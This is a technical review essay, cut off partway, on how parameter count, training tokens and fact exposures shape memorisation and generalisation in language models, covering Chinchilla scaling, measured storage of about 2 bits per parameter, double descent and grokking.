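# How Model Size and Training Steps Affect Whether Language Models Memorise or Generalise Facts

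## Facts, memorisation and the compute-optimal rule

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until those probabilities fit a large body of text. The numbers that store spelling and syntax also come to store facts, such as the capitals of countries, people's birthdays and who directed which film. How many facts a model holds depends on how large it is, how long it trained and how often each fact came up. These factors may also affect whether it can use a fact in a new sentence or only repeat the sentence it was trained on. Researchers have measured the effect of each factor, but they disagree about how the effects combine.

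### Parameters, tokens, steps and exposures

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and the number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare surname may take several. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

At each training step, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the predictions, and makes all those changes at once. The number of steps times the batch size gives D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used batches of 2^19 (524,288) tokens and by default ran 250,000 steps, for a total of 131 billion tokens. The dataset held about 23 billion, so a full run made nearly six passes, or epochs, through it.

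Epochs are a poor guide to how often a model meets a particular fact. A fact, here, is a subject, a relation and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and an exposure is one appearance of it in any wording. An encyclopaedia gives the American capital in its article on the country and again in articles on presidents, museums and marches. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, think it plausible that a single pass through Wikipedia exposes this fact 1,000 times, and a pass through Common Crawl, a very large scrape of the web, a million times. (These are guesses at the order of magnitude; they did not count.)

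Their own experiments show how the number of exposures to a fact can differ from the number of epochs. They invented people, gave each one attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and wrote the biographies in three ways. When each person had one fixed biography, 1,000 exposures took 1,000 epochs. When another language model had rewritten each biography 40 times, 1,000 exposures took 25 epochs. When a program generated new wording every time, using about 50 sentence templates per attribute and putting the sentences in any order, 1,000 exposures took less than one epoch, because the same text almost never appeared twice.

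### Loss and bits

The usual score for a language model is its loss. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, which is also the unit of information. Picking out one value from 256 equally likely ones takes 8 bits, since 2^8 = 256. Suppose a person's birthplace is one of 256 towns. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 8 bits on the answer. If after training it gives the right town a probability of one half, its loss there is 1 bit, and it has stored 7 of the 8. So a model can hold part of a fact. (Papers on scaling mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

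Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. The birth date, one of 67,200 possible dates, accounts for 16 bits. The birth city, university, major and employer add between 6 and 9 bits each, and the pronoun adds 1. The city where the person works adds nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, which a model can infer once it has learned where each company is based.

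### One fact, followed through three meanings

One of these invented people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born in Princeton and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) use her biography to distinguish reciting a fact from knowing it. We will use it to draw a third distinction as well.

A model has memorised something about Anya if it stores information about her that it could not infer from general patterns. Her birthplace, Princeton, cannot be inferred from her name or her employer, so a model that correctly completes the sentence from her biography must have stored her birthplace during training.

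A model generalises to new data when it gets better at predicting text that was not in its training data. Suppose the same model is given the biography of a stranger who also works for Meta Platforms. It has no information about where the stranger was born, but it can predict that a town will be named at that point in the sentence, and it can predict Menlo Park as the place of work. These predictions lower its loss on the new biography without using any stored facts about the stranger.

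A model generalises a fact when it can use it to answer a question that never occurred in training, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" To do this, it must have memorised the fact and be able to retrieve it in a way the training text did not show. A model can have the first ability without the second. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that reproduced the biographies but scored close to zero on such questions. Much confusion in this field comes from using "generalisation" both for this ability, which requires memorisation, and for another that, on some accounts, competes with memorisation.

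In practice, it is hard to tell memorising from predicting well. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the digits may have stored them or may have done the multiplication. To separate the two, the paper uses a reference model that stands for the general patterns. It compares how many bits it takes to write down the training item with the reference model's help and with the help of the reference model and the trained model together. The difference is what the trained model has memorised. A reference model that can multiply needs almost no bits for the digits, so the trained model can save almost nothing. The same reference model still needs 16 bits for Anya's birth date, and a trained model can save all 16.

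The weak point in Morris and colleagues' measure of memorisation is the reference they compare the model against. For random strings, they know the true distribution exactly. For real text, they use a larger model trained on a much wider collection that includes the smaller model's training text, so anything both models have memorised isn't counted.

### How researchers measure what a model has stored

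The simplest measure is exact recall, which gives the model the subject and relation and checks the value it produces. Multiple choice is an easier test. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned 28,108 facts from the database Wikidata into questions with four options each, and counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer. Guessing scores 25%, and a model can also answer correctly by ruling out the wrong options, so scores are higher than they would be on free recall.

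Studies of privacy and copyright look at whole passages instead. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly when prompted with the tokens that preceded it in the training data. If the training text has "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right digits, the number is extractable. Most of the paper's tests used strings of 50 tokens. But some text is easy to continue even for a model that never saw it. Given the same prompts, a similar-sized model trained on a different dataset completed about 6% of them, against 40% for the model under study.

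Models are much more likely to reproduce short strings than long ones without having memorised them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training data ended. With strings of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it was trained on and 1.84% of comparable later ones, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. Most facts have values shorter than 10 tokens, so a study of facts needs either invented facts or a matching set absent from the model's training data.

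Measuring memorisation in bits accounts for partly learned facts and allows comparison between facts of different sizes. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on only the tokens that carry the facts and subtract it from the information the facts contain. The difference can also be used to define a model's capacity, the most information it can store under a given way of training, usually stated in bits per parameter.

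None of these three shows that a model can use a fact, so researchers test that by asking questions in new wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people, along with questions and answers about half of them, so that the question format would be familiar. They then tested it on questions about the other half, counting only answers that matched exactly.

### Where 20 tokens per parameter comes from

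The best-known rule for choosing the number of parameters N and training tokens D comes from work on loss. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If C is fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

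Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along smooth power laws. When size is the only limit on performance, each doubling of it multiplies the loss by about 0.95. They concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into size, with the best parameter count N growing as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best number of training tokens D growing only as C^0.27. Developers followed this rule in models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

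Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. For each level of compute they looked for the size with the lowest loss, by comparing runs of different lengths and by varying the size within nine fixed budgets. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

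L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the price of a finite model, and the term with D the price of finite training. For a model of 137 million parameters and 2.74 billion tokens the three come to 1.69, 0.70 and 0.93, a loss of 3.32 nats per token.

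Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split of compute C between model size N and training text D, which satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this split, a small percentage increase in model size lowers the loss as much as the same percentage increase in text. If α and β are about equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, so their ratio stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

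The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is an empirical result. Hoffmann and colleagues projected from their training curves that the compute-optimal amount of training data was 8.0 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters and 20.2 billion for one with a billion. They then tested the projection with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and beat it on almost every test.

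For the largest models, the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, far more than the expected 20 or so. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to a fitting program that had stopped too early, made worse by rounding. Their refit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and it brings the ratio back to about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio also holds under different ways of counting the original models' parameters. The formula is less reliable where model size and amount of text are most out of proportion. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, report errors of several percent there.

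Most of the causes of the two teams' disagreement involve small models, so they matter to anyone working with such models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed its causes one at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's last layer out of the compute, had used a warm-up period (the opening stretch in which the size of the updates rises) that was too long for small models, and had not tuned the batch size and other settings to each model size. Correcting all three lowered the exponent from above 0.8 to about 0.5. The schedule by which the updates shrink again later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, turned out to matter little. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives nearly the older exponent from the newer formula by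 simulating small models and leaving out their embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. This table can be a large share of a small model. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, at 768 numbers each, takes up 39 million of the 124 million parameters.

### From tokens to steps, and from loss to facts

Lv and colleagues take the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter as their reference point. Their smallest model has 137,177,856 parameters, so the ratio gives 2,743,557,120 tokens. That is about 5,500 steps with batches of half a million tokens, or about 55,000 steps with batches of 50,000. The ratio sets the number of tokens but not the number of steps, so a step count means little without the batch size. Large batches can also leave a small model with too few updates. The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has 5 million parameters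 and would reach 20 tokens per parameter after fewer than 200 steps of 2^19 tokens. They think even a few hundred steps is probably too few.

The ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N) also doesn't determine how many times a model sees each fact. Lv and colleagues inserted each of their facts between 10 and 10,000 times into a corpus of 58 billion tokens, and knowing N and D isn't enough to distinguish these runs.

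Above all, the law describes average loss, and recall of facts contributes very little to that average. If a fact worth 8 bits comes up once in a million tokens, a model that learns it perfectly lowers its average loss by eight millionths of a bit per token, too little to show on a loss curve. Allen-Zhu and Li make the same point with the stock phrases in their biographies, which take up most of the tokens but contain no knowledge. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that 20 to 1 is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. The best split can differ for other goals. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that knowledge questions favour larger models than average loss does.

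### Three accounts

Loss curves therefore do not establish how memorising relates to generalising, and researchers have offered three accounts. The first, which draws on the capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li, holds that a model's size fixes how much it can store, and that the model memorises until this capacity is full and only then has to rely on general patterns. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) proposes the second, in which memorising and generalising proceed at different speeds and the model's size affects which finishes first. In the third account, the training mixture is the deciding factor, because facts compete for space with everything else in the text and a model stores those that appear often enough to justify the space.

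## The view that size sets a fixed storage budget

Most of the evidence that each parameter of a language model stores a fixed number of bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. Morris and colleagues also found a fixed amount, using random strings instead of facts, and linked the start of generalisation to the point when a model's storage is full. The evidence for a fixed amount is good, at least for models that have trained long enough. The evidence for the link to generalisation is mostly that generalisation starts at about the time storage fills up.

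### Counting the bits in a population

Allen-Zhu and Li's program generated each person's details by choosing at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. These allow about 212 trillion combinations, so each biography contains log2(212 trillion) = 47.6 bits of information.

Names add a little more. The program builds each name from three lists, of 400, 400 and 1,000 entries, so 160 million names are possible, and a model that knows the population also knows which of them are in use. If there are a million people, that is one possible name in 160, which costs log2(160) = 7.3 bits per person. So each person carries about 55 bits and the million people carry about 55 million. (A name costs less in a larger population. With ten million people, one possible name in 16 is in use, and the cost falls to 4 bits.)

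To find how much of this a model has stored, they calculate its bits per parameter, R:

R = M × [log2(A / e^a) + log2(S / e^s)] / N

M is the number of people and N is the number of parameters. A is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S is the number of possible sets of attributes, 212 trillion. The model's average loss is a on a whole name and s on a whole set of attributes. Both losses are in nats and leave out the stock phrases in between.

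A model that has stored nothing about anyone's attributes spreads its probability evenly over all S lives, so e^s equals S and the second term is log2(1) = 0. A model that has stored them all has s = 0 and gets the full 47.6 bits. Even a perfect model has some loss on names, because it cannot predict whose biography comes next. The best it can do is give each of the M names equal probability, which makes e^a equal to M and leaves the 7.3 bits.

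A counting argument links low loss to how much information the parameters hold. Suppose the program could have drawn any of 2^B equally likely populations, and the model reproduces whichever one it trained on. Each population must then produce different parameters, so the parameters need at least 2^B possible settings, which takes B bits. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this that covers partly learned facts, which gives the formula for R. R is therefore a lower bound on the information the parameters hold. The proof needs facts drawn at random, because a programmer could write a fixed list into the model's code, and the model would then reproduce it without using any parameters.

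### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on data about 10,000 to 10 million people, with 1,000 exposures per person. The best models consistently stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Deep, narrow models stored as much as wide, shallow ones, though models with a single layer stored slightly less.

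At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 27 million parameters to store the 55 million bits describing the million people, and a model of that size has no spare capacity. Models with at most 1.8 bits to learn per parameter learned nearly everything, so about 31 million parameters is a safer choice for close to perfect recall.

Training on one million people took 870,000 steps, each on 192 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 86 billion tokens in all. The evidence is thinner for populations of two million or more. The paper tested only one model size for each of these, close to the expected limit, because the run with ten million people alone used 64 processors for eight and a half days.

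The best models still reached 2 bits per parameter when the facts about each person were numbered IDs instead of birthdays and employers. Across these experiments, the number of IDs per person varied from 1 to 50, each ID had 1 to 50 parts, and each part came from a pool of 10 to 10,000 options. Capacity was only slightly lower when each person had one fixed biography, or 40 versions written by another language model. Allen-Zhu and Li think that a model trained on fixed biographies uses some of its capacity to store the order of the sentences, and that the other language model added different irrelevant details to each version, which also took up capacity.

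Rewritten versions of the biographies take up almost no extra capacity. A model does not need to be forty times as large to learn forty versions of every biography, so the models must have stored most facts once rather than once per version. They could also use most of what they stored. When the researchers trained the models further on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half, the results followed the same trend as plain recall, except that models right at their limit answered about 1.2 times less accurately.

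A separate team repeated the biography test in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), comparing ordinary models with looped ones, which pass the text through the same layers several times. Parameters and computation usually increase together, which makes it hard to tell which one storage depends on. Looping four times takes about four times as much computation but adds no parameters. With 1 to 40 million parameters and 1,000 exposures, both kinds of model stored about 2 bits per parameter, which strengthens the case that storage depends on parameters. Looping did help on tasks that required combining facts, such as naming the teacher of someone's instructor.

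There is a theoretical reason to expect something like this. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) studies a simple kind of memory in which every subject and every value has its own random direction in a space of many dimensions. In its plainest form the memory is a square grid of numbers. Storing a fact means adding a pattern to the grid that turns the subject's direction into the value's. Each new pattern slightly disturbs the ones already there, and with too many of them recall starts to fail. The paper proves that such memories can hold a number of facts on the order of the number of parameters, give or take logarithmic factors, and that this is close to the best possible. (Not everyone accepts that real models keep to this proportion: *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports storage that grows much faster than the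 parameter count.)

### What changes the figure

Training length changes the storage budget most. At 100 exposures per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, half as much as at 1,000. At that rate, storing the million people would take about 55 million parameters. The same pattern applies to facts of different frequency within a single model, so a fact that appears 100 times during training is stored at roughly the lower rate. A parameter can eventually hold 2 bits, but most facts in ordinary text may never appear often enough to reach that figure.

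A model's design affects how quickly it fills its storage budget. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the LLaMA and Mistral designs, on which many open models build, stored as much as GPT-2. So did a version of GPT-2 without its MLP layers, which people often assume hold the facts. After only 100 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and the version without MLP layers stored more than 1.5 times less. The researchers traced LLaMA and Mistral's shortfall to a variant of the MLP layer that is less stable in training.

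Allen-Zhu and Li also tried storing each parameter less precisely. Their models trained with 16-bit numbers, and rounding those to 8 bits (int8) after training did not measurably reduce capacity, even in models at their limit. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, so those models were using a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) after training cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that high-quality 4-bit models may need to take the rounding into account while they train.

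In a mixture-of-experts model, nearly all the parameters store facts, including those that a given token doesn't use. Many of the layers in such a model contain a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and each token goes through only one or two of them. With 32 experts per layer, a token used 8.8% of the parameters. If storage depended only on the parameters in use, capacity should have dropped more than tenfold, but it dropped by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 at 100.

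From these results, Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "can and only can" store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This extrapolates far beyond their main experiments, in which the largest model had half a billion parameters. They estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks total 20.5 billion words, and they believe those words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but they did not measure this.

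*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can reproduce, using a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter as its theoretical basis. The effect of exposures makes this harder, because a model that reproduces few obscure facts may be small, or it may be large but trained on those facts only a handful of times.

### Junk text

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether junk in the training data affects how much models store from useful text. They took one eighth of the training tokens from useful biographies and seven eighths from junk biographies of 100 million other people. Each useful person still got 100 exposures, so the whole run was eight times longer. But the models stored only about one twentieth as much about the useful people as they did without the junk.

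More training reduced the shortfall to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000, still measured against 100 exposures without junk. Even ten times as many exposures did not quite make up for the junk data.

When the junk seven eighths of the training data repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as well as they did without junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia, reduced the harm from junk that did not repeat, even though the models were given no explanation of the token. The loss in capacity at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the models did as well as models with 100 exposures and no junk.

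Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning, which fits the numbers better than the idea that junk filled the model's storage. In a run with 200,000 useful people, each junk person appeared 0.2 times on average, and the models learned almost nothing about them. Labelling the front of a biography doesn't add storage either. A natural guess is that the label lets the model treat unlabelled names as unpredictable and limit its updates to the names worth learning. Either way, the rest of the training text reduced what each parameter held to about a twentieth of a bit, when it could have held 2 bits. This is the central evidence for the view that the training mixture decides which facts a model stores.

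The table applies each measurement to the million people and their 55 million bits. The bits per parameter come from experiments, and the model sizes are calculated from them. The last model size assumes that junk data would reduce the bits per parameter as much in a much larger model.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 27 million |
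| 1,000 exposures, nearly perfect recall | 1.8 | 31 million |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts per layer | about 1.5 | 36 million |
| 1,000 exposures, rounded to int4 | 0.7 | 78 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 55 million |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | about 0.05 | 1.1 billion |

### Random strings

Morris and colleagues wanted to measure capacity with no language in the way. Their measure, the bits a trained model saves on an item beyond what a reference model saves, goes by the name of unintended memorisation:

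unintended memorisation of x = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

H is the length of the shortest possible description of x given the models named. Nobody can compute this length, so the paper estimates it from probabilities. If a model assigns a text probability p, encoding the text with that model takes about −log2(p) bits. When two models are available, the estimate uses whichever assigns the higher probability. For example, if the reference model assigns a passage a probability of 2^−60 and the trained model assigns it 2^−20, the trained model has memorised 60 − 20 = 40 bits of the passage. If the reference model assigns the higher probability, the score is zero.

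Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can encode them in fewer bits only by memorising them. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of random strings and added up the bits saved. The total rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling, which grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 704 bits, or 11 per token. A model with 10 million parameters could hold about 36 million bits, so it would be full after about 51,000 such strings. If it were trained on 100,000, its total would stay the same, and it would store on average about half of the information in each string.

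Doubling the number of bits used for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. Models with 16-bit parameters (bf16) stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit parameters (fp32) stored 3.83. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rounding parameters to 8 bits does not reduce capacity. Capacity depends mainly on the number of trainable parameters, and most of the bits in each parameter store no information.

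### When the text outgrows the model

The experiments with random strings could not test generalisation, because random strings contain nothing to generalise. Morris and colleagues therefore also trained models on samples of increasing size from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text. For each model, they measured unintended memorisation of the training text and loss on held-out text, which the model had not seen in training.

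With small samples, the models memorised what they could, and their loss on held-out text rose as they memorised more. This continued until the sample contained about as much information as the model could store. With larger samples, the held-out loss fell again, and the models memorised less of their training text. Statisticians call this kind of curve double descent because, in its full form, the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

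Morris and colleagues' explanation is that a full model has to share information between items. The invented biographies show how this could work. A model with plenty of room and only ten biographies to learn can store each one separately, including the city where the person works. With a million people, storing that city for each person would take up to 8 million bits. But the city depends only on the employer, so a model can instead learn the headquarters cities of all 263 employers, which takes at most about 2,100 bits. It can use the remaining capacity for birthplaces, which follow no rule. It can also predict where someone new works from their employer, so its loss on new biographies goes down.

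If this is right, all models in ordinary use are far past the point where sharing starts. By the Chinchilla formula, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, per token. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is about 49 bits of unpredictable text per parameter, more than 13 times the capacity Morris and colleagues measured. The phase in which a model fills up would appear only in experiments with unusually little text.

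The first version of the paper said that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. The 2026 ICML version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word from its abstract and says only that memorisation decreases as the models begin to generalise. This change seems wise, because grokking happens in one model during training, long after it has memorised its examples. The FineWeb curve compares different models, each trained on a different amount of text, and a reader could easily mistake it for a record of a single training run.

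### From random strings to facts

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter should not be applied to facts. At that rate, the million people would fit into 15 million parameters, little more than half the number that Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements imply. The 3.6 and the earlier 2 come from different tasks under different training, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the 3.6 as a refinement of the 2.

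One difference is that the strings were repeated far more often than the biographies. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. The 10-million-parameter model in the example above would therefore train on each of its 51,000 strings about 40,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Going from 100 exposures to 1,000 doubled the capacity for facts, so training longer on the biographies may close some of the gap, although Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that there is much more to gain.

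The tasks also differ in what the model must do. Reciting a random string only requires continuing a fixed sequence, while reciting a birthday requires connecting a name to a date across about 50 different wordings. For birthdays, the model must also use some of its parameters to learn English sentences, which the measure doesn't count. The type of test matters even when no language is involved. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* followed Morris and colleagues' method with small transformers, but gave each short random input a single random label to remember, and got 0.785 bits per parameter.

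The highest figure for fully trained models is almost five times the lowest. Within each experiment, though, the number of stored bits rises almost linearly with the number of parameters. The useful result is therefore the proportional relation, and anyone who needs the constant would need to measure it on their own kind of fact, with their own number of exposures.

In the other direction, a count based on independent attributes overstates how much room real facts take. The program drew the invented attributes independently, so Anya's university gives no hint about her birthplace. Such hints are common among real people, and a model that has learned them needs fewer bits per person.

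### What the reference model hides

Nobody knows the true probabilities for web text, so measured memorisation depends on which model serves as the reference. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in language models, explains that researchers often use a general-purpose model as the reference when they test a model given further training on a narrow task. The general-purpose model has learned grammar and common phrases but not the task. A model that has learned the task well will assign much higher probability to the task's text than the reference does, so it will seem to have memorised even passages that were not in its training data.

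Morris and colleagues' figures for unintended memorisation on FineWeb could instead be too low, because their reference model had trained on the same text. But the double descent does not depend on the reference model, because it is a curve of plain loss on held-out text.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use a stricter comparison. They train the same model again without a given string and record the lowest loss it reaches on that string from learning the rest of the language. They call the string memorised only if the original model reaches a lower loss than this. Because this would take an extra training run for every string, in most of their tests they substitute an unseen string of about the same frequency.

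The choice of measure can reverse the order in which a model is found to memorise strings. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on an artificial language and followed three strings, one common, one less common and one rare. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. By the stricter measure, which requires the model to predict a string better than it could without having stored it, the model memorised the rare string first and the common one last. The common string is built from rules that many other strings share, so the model could predict it well from those rules and took longer to exceed that level.

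### Cause or coincidence

The best evidence that models generalise because their storage is full is that the peak in held-out loss moves with model size. Larger models need a larger sample to reach the peak, which in each case comes at about the point predicted from the random strings. This match would mean little at a single size, but because it holds across sizes, it shows that capacity plays some part in generalisation.

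The storage limit's role in how well the model handles new text is less clear, because other things change along with the sample size. Larger samples contain more variety, and if the length of training stays the same, the model sees each passage fewer times. Both changes should improve performance on new text even in a model with unlimited storage.

An older explanation for double descent does not involve sharing. A model with just enough room to fit every item in its sample can do so in very few ways. It has to fit the accidents in the data along with the patterns, which makes its predictions for new items worse. With more data, it can no longer fit all the accidents, and they begin to cancel out. This explanation puts the peak in the same place as the sharing explanation does. But it also predicts that a model with much more room than it needs can generalise well, because it can fit the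 data in many ways and training may settle on a smooth one. If models generalised only because they lacked room, such a model should memorise instead.

A cleaner test would use the same text but leave the model less room to store it, for instance by making it memorise random strings at the same time. If lack of room causes models to generalise, they should then start to do so with smaller samples of text.

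A model can also have more training data than it can store and still have unused capacity. With such data, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, although they had room for 2. They stored far less still when junk was mixed into the data. A model trained on its text only once or twice may never fill up, however much text there is, yet such models generalise very well.

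Evidence from single training runs also counts against the idea that a model first fills its storage and then generalises. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, with 18 models of up to 13 billion parameters, models had memorised some strings but not others by the time they performed best on unseen strings, so memorising and learning the language happened together. *Position* (2026) reports that models take in text most readily when they are 10 to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more free space before that. One possible reason is that a model has to learn something of the language before it can store a passage of it, in which case some generalising has to come first.

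All of this is consistent with a limit on storage, but it casts doubt on the claim that models generalise because they have reached that limit. The small models in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* are even harder to reconcile with that claim, because they generalise while they still have unused capacity.

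## The view that memorising and generalising race each other

On this view, training pushes a model towards memorising and generalising at the same time, and the faster of the two shows first. Model size matters because it speeds them up by different amounts. The view is an alternative to the idea that models generalise because they run out of room to memorise, which cannot be the reason if a model generalises while it still has room. Experiments with small models and arithmetic support the view fairly well, though less neatly than their main correlation suggests. The case is much weaker for facts, because many facts follow no rule that a model could learn.

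### Larger models memorise in fewer passes

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) gave the first good evidence that a model's size affects how fast it memorises. They trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 103 million tokens of ordinary text. They counted a token as memorised if the model rated it the most probable next token given the preceding text. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorise 90% of the training tokens.

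Tirumala and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why larger models memorise faster. The first was the learning rate, which controls how big each update is, but larger models were still faster when the learning rate was the same. The second was overfitting, in which a model gets worse at new text as it fits its training text more closely. Overfitting did not fully explain the difference, because larger models had memorised more before their loss on held-out text began to rise. The researchers left the cause open. They also found that larger models forgot less. When they inserted a batch of new text into training once and then continued without it, recall of the batch fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models.

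Their measure counts a token as memorised even if anyone who knows English could have guessed it. Larger models also learn English in fewer passes, so the result mixes the speed of memorising with the speed of generalising, which a race account has to keep separate. Real memorising probably contributed to the result, since the models learned nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives, and a number is hard to guess from grammar.

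### Grokking

Memorising and generalising are easier to tell apart in arithmetic, because a model that has found the rule can answer questions that were not in its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. Similarly, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 division questions, and the researchers trained a small transformer (the design behind most language models) on half of them. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the model could not work from the digits.

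The model first stored 4,656 separate answers and later found the rule. It got nearly every training question right in under 1,000 steps. On the half of the questions held out of training, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

They chose that run's settings to lengthen the delay, and turned off weight decay, a common setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The amount of data also strongly affects the delay. On a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects, they trained models on various shares of the possible questions. When the share was around 25 to 30%, removing another 1% raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time to memorise tended to fall. With plenty of data, accuracy on new questions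 rose at roughly the same time as accuracy on the training questions.

A model that already gets every training question right has little error left to correct, so it is odd that it later learns the rule. One explanation is that memorising is quick but needs large parameters, while the rule gives the same answers with smaller ones, so weight decay slowly favours the rule. This explanation is incomplete, because the run with the million-step delay had no weight decay.

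Grokking is also fragile. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used addition modulo 97, found it only within a narrow range of weight decay. Too little or too much weight decay prevented the model from generalising. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with only 12,000 parameters memorised only slightly before it generalised.

### Timing each process on its own

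In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye measured the speeds of generalising and memorising separately. They timed generalising by training a model on half of the division questions modulo a prime and counting the epochs until it got 99% of the other half right. They timed memorising by training the same kind of model on an equal number of examples made of random symbols, which it could only memorise, and counting the epochs until it got 99% of those right. They used ten primes from 97 to 139 and dozens of model sizes, and ran each combination with ten random seeds, which set the starting values and the choice of data.

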